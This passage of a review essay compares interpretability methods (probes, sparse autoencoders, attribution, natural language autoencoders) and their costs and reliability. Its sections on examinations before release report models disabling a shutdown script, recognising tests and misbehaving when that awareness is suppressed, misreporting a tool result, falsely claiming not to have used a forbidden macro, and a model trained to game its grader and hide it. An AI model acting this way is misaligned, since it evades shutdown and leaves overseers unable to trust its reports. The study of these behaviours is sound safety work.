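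The audit also treats the IOI paper too harshly. It criticises the paper for not addressing an objection that someone else published a year later. It also records no test that could have counted against the paper's claims, although Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit and reported a large gap. The audit makes a reasonable case that papers should state their assumptions more clearly, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

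### Proposed standards and the case against strict ones

Lin and Liu want researchers who make a causal claim in a paper to say so in the abstract and name the strategy that supports the claim. They also want researchers to list the assumptions in the main text, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from a result to a mechanism, and they add that the choice of measurement affects all of them. Besides treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis, researchers should:

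- separate information that is present from information the model uses
- separate the fact that a component matters from what it does
- find out how the components depend on one another
- look for what stays the same across conditions and training runs.

A study can address some of these principles and return to the others later. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure whether following the principles improves results. But most experiments that distinguish kinds of disagreement would fit within them.

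Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticism, and use them to develop guidelines that auditors could apply. Examples of these guidelines include trying several sets of prompts and reporting cases where a method fails. They haven't yet built a community of users or tested the idea.

Mahale offers a numerical rule for the narrower purpose of deciding whether an explanation is reliable enough for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. Even at its most lenient, the rule requires at least 80% of reasonable analysis settings to produce the same claim. For the IOI task, 41% of settings produced the most common claim. The rule measures consistency but not truth, since a method with a strong bias could give the same wrong answer every time.

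Some researchers may object that formal standards would stifle creativity or not suit every project. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and that the community should drop any that prove arbitrary. They also think the field benefited from starting without fixed rules. Lin and Liu raise the worry that authors would fill a compulsory section with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions accompanied by real tests.

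A more fundamental objection is that practical success is enough. Joshi and colleagues attribute this view to Nanda and others, who argued in 2025 for judging interpretability by its results on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test supports a broader conclusion only if we can rule out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They point to SAE-based probes that failed when the data changed.

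The worry that standards will limit creativity is most justified early in a project. Gurnee and colleagues could hardly have listed their assumptions about line breaking before they used an exploratory graph to work out what to look for. Standards would do less harm if they depended on the strength of the final claim. Researchers need a patching experiment and a control to report that 12 neurons can change an answer, and they also need to search for other neurons that could do the same before reporting that the 12 are the mechanism.

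## Cost, coverage and reliability in choosing a combination

Stronger claims need more experiments, and the methods differ enormously in how much compute an experiment takes. Patching a small model takes almost none. Munigety tested the heads of GPT-2 small one by one in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, and all the experiments in that study took about twenty minutes.

Training a dictionary for a large model takes far more compute. The biggest public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B have about a million features for a single layer. Each feature has an encoder row and a decoder direction of 3,584 numbers, so one SAE contains over 7 billion numbers, nearly as many as the model itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per number for each token, so a billion tokens would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That would take one H100, a data-centre GPU, more than a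 day for just one of the model's 42 layers. Most researchers avoid this training by downloading a public dictionary, but that limits them to the models and layers that someone else has covered.

Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words, also require a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the main stage of training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours.

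The table compares the main methods. Few studies report how many hours their researchers worked, so the entries for researcher time are rough estimates.

| Method | Needs | Computing cost | Researcher time | Covers | Commonest false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, labelled examples | Minutes | Hours, mostly collecting examples | One property chosen in advance | Finds information that the model doesn't use |
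| Attribution | Weights, usually paired prompts | Two or three passes per prompt | Hours | All components or features, on the prompts studied | Misses backups, or credits parts that are active on every prompt |
| SAE features | Activations, a trained dictionary | High to train, low to use | Days, mostly checking labels | One layer, minus the reconstruction error | A plausible label that is too broad or has hidden exceptions |
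| Attribution graph | Weights, transcoders for every layer | Very high to train, low per prompt | Hours to days per prompt | One prompt, from input to output | A tidy path that leaves out much of the computation |
| Attention analysis | Weights, plus a dictionary to explain scores | Low | Days per head | Movement between positions | Treats a high attention weight as a large influence |
| Ablation and patching | Weights, a suitable baseline or paired prompts | One run per component and prompt | Days, mostly designing prompts | Whatever the researcher changes | Underestimates a part that others can replace |
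| Natural language autoencoder | Weights, two trained copies of the model | Very high to train, about 500 words or word pieces per activation | Minutes to read, much longer to check | One activation, on any topic | Invented details |

An SAE with a good reconstruction score can still give false results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of those features.

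### The usual order of work

Researchers usually start with attribution, which takes little compute, to narrow the search. They then read features to form a hypothesis, use attention to find the route information takes, and test the result by ablation. They work in this order mainly because there are too many features to ablate one by one. A 14-token prompt with 100 active features at each token has 1,400 active features per layer, or 58,800 across the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and ablating each separately would take as many runs. Attribution patching can rank them all in three passes, and ablating the top 50 then takes 50 runs.

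Features come next because a ranked list of components doesn't show what information each one carries. A hypothesis about that information also narrows down which attention heads and positions to examine. Ablation comes last because a good test needs a specific prediction and a baseline that removes one kind of information while keeping the rest. Researchers can rarely design such a baseline before they have some idea of what the information is.

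In this order, ablation can expose a component that attribution wrongly included but not one that it left out, because only shortlisted components are ablated. It is therefore safer to keep a long shortlist and to repeat the attribution after removing the strongest components. In the IOI circuit, that second pass made the backup heads much easier to find. A comparison prompt helps when attribution gives too much credit, as with the high credit that Chen and colleagues found in the first layer on every prompt.

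The order also depends on what is already available. Without a public dictionary, it makes sense to patch first, as Munigety did, because the result shows which layer to train an SAE on. Patching and then training one SAE takes less compute than training twelve. With contrasting prompts, as in the study of negation, researchers can also intervene before looking at any features.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

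An SAE often adds work without improving the result when the goal is to detect a known property. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE features with raw activations as inputs to classifiers on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence follows from another. The SAE probes were simple classifiers trained on the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

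To keep the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, without seeing the test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAEs also gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, which were the conditions where the researchers had expected them to help.

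SAE probes also performed worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" and then tested in a different language. Its eight features included one for living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the probe a little, so irrelevant features caused part of the problem. The follow-up post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried harder to find a strong baseline.

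In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to real monitoring. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which add text meant to get around the model's refusals. The data also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful question. The test set used different datasets and jailbreaks from the training set.

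Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new prompts. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than those trained on the raw activations, which suggests that some of the useful information was in the reconstruction error.

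Sparse autoencoder features helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. Harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a probe could have learned the formatting instead of harmfulness. However, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar insights into data quality from simpler methods.

Both comparisons gave probes an advantage, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labels for it. When Marks and colleagues corrected a biased profession classifier, reading features let them remove a bias that an ordinary probe would have learned from the labels. The two comparisons are therefore a good reason not to use an SAE for a known target, but weaker evidence against using one to discover unknown targets.

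### When one method is enough

A monitor that only has to detect something needs one method, such as a probe, and a careful test of its error rates. The model need not use the information the probe detects, as long as the probe keeps working on new inputs. Anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour also needs an intervention, because a feature can remain a good detector after losing most of its causal effect.

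Sometimes even a probe is unnecessary. Google DeepMind researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they saw no need to examine its activations. This answered the practical question of what caused the behaviour, but not how the model weighed the two instructions internally.

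### Describing an activation in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives the activation $h$ in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor R reads the description and outputs a vector:

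$$\text{text} = V(h), \qquad \hat{h} = R(\text{text}), \qquad \text{error} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Training improves the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward to descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A description can reduce this error without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to guess what a model would be attending to at the end of a passage. At that stage, an NLA typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs they studied explained 60 to 80%.

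Researchers can test the descriptions by editing them. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme that the model went on to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. With a strong enough addition, "rabbit" disappeared and the model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". However, the change succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

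The same descriptions contained invented text, including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text were plausible 64% of the time when they concerned a theme, 28% when they named an entity and 24% when they gave a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes and distrust single details because they found that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens.

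Checking claims against the prompt catches invented quotations, but not false claims about what the model is planning. The reconstruction score doesn't help much either. The robustness study trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. They explained 70% and 68% of the variance, but only 7.6% and 0.7% of their claims, respectively, were plausible.

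Both kinds of summary usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain much of this result. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, still explained 67% of the variance. These NLAs were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the rates may not apply to larger models. But the results show that a description can be almost entirely wrong and still allow a good reconstruction.

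### Examinations before release

Developers have started to combine these methods when they test a model before release. In 2025, Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. SAE features did not do better than this simple vector.

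This intervention is good evidence that the original 0% was unreliable. The 8% is harder to interpret because the result depends on the vector. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail someone in a simulated scenario. The 8% therefore doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

In the 2026 examination of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers mostly used NLAs to generate hypotheses to check with other methods. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They searched the training data and found foreign prompts that had been translated into English while their answers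 remained in the original language. The evidence for this explanation came from the changed prompt and the training data, not from an intervention on the activations.

Opus 4.6 misreported the output of a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph was consistent with this: features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed those for numbers ending in 92. Two methods therefore support this account, but the graph only estimates influence, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report ablating these features.

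An NLA description suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was trying to fool a grader. The model had used a macro after being told not to, and had added a line to its code stating that it hadn't used one. The researchers tested this kind of reasoning in Opus 4.6 on a much simpler task. They asked for an odd number but noted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA description and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token. This produced odd answers much more often than adding a random vector did. The result supports the NLA explanation of the simple task, but the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and did not recur through Anthropic's public interface. The result also doesn't confirm the explanation for Mythos Preview, which is a different model.

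The most systematic check was whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. The researchers read NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary chats.

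Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then added a direction for test awareness to the activations, and the measured rate rose on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction lowered the rate. This confirms that the NLA responds to the relevant information, but not that the percentages are accurate. On the blackmail test, for example, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model's output mentioned it openly, apparently because the 50 tokens usually did not include the short passage that mentioned it.

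A test with a known answer gives a better idea of how much NLAs help. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked an AI agent to find the reason for the model's odd behaviour, which included adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% with other tools. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual habits but not what connected them. The NLA was clearly useful, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of attempts, so failing to find a hidden aim this way doesn't show that a model has none.

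Google DeepMind relied on simpler evidence for Gemini 3 Pro. Researchers read transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning and found some awareness of being tested, along with outbursts of apparent frustration.

### Whether a full mechanism is worth the cost

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in December 2025 that more researchers who share their main goal of making advanced AI go well should take a practical approach instead of aiming for complete explanations. Their "pragmatic" programme starts with a practical problem and a task that measures progress on it, such as finding a hidden goal trained into a model. Researchers first try the methods that take the least effort and develop a new one only if those fail. Open-ended exploration is welcome, but the team aims to see within two weeks whether an idea shows promise.

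Their reasons are that reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing, self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret, and existing methods deal poorly with the long reasoning and tool use of today's models. They also think their own work on SAEs in 2024 would have gone faster if they had measured practical results instead of reconstruction. They still recommend SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. They don't want reverse engineering to stop, but they would judge it by the same practical tests.

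Leo Gao argues for continuing in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. He likens a full mechanism to a proper debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will fail on a future model.

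Gao's main evidence comes from models trained so that most of their weights are zero. In these models, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as the IOI task, and researchers can often understand the circuit in a day. The IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. But the two results come from different models, and Gao acknowledges that his team built new ones that were easier to interpret. He expects the techniques to extend to existing models, but whether they will is still an open question, and a crucial one for anyone who wants to examine a model already in use.

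One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. A person could still answer particular questions with good but incomplete evidence, though the reader saw little difference between that and the pragmatic approach. In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a reader raised the opposite objection, arguing that asking for practical results within ten years would have steered Newton and Darwin away from their discoveries. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements.

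The pragmatic and ambitious sides disagree more about how researchers should spend their time next than about methods. Barez and colleagues list the two approaches among six orientations in the field. For existing large models, the pragmatic side currently has better evidence. A vector from one pair of prompts changed the conclusion of a safety test, while attribution graphs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts their developers tried.

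A detailed mechanism can still reveal failures that a detector would miss. The mechanism led Gurnee and colleagues to suspect that "@@" would disrupt the line breaks, whereas a probe for the number of characters in a line could have worked perfectly without giving them that idea. Knowing the mechanism is most useful when a failure would be serious and nobody can list in advance the inputs that might cause it.
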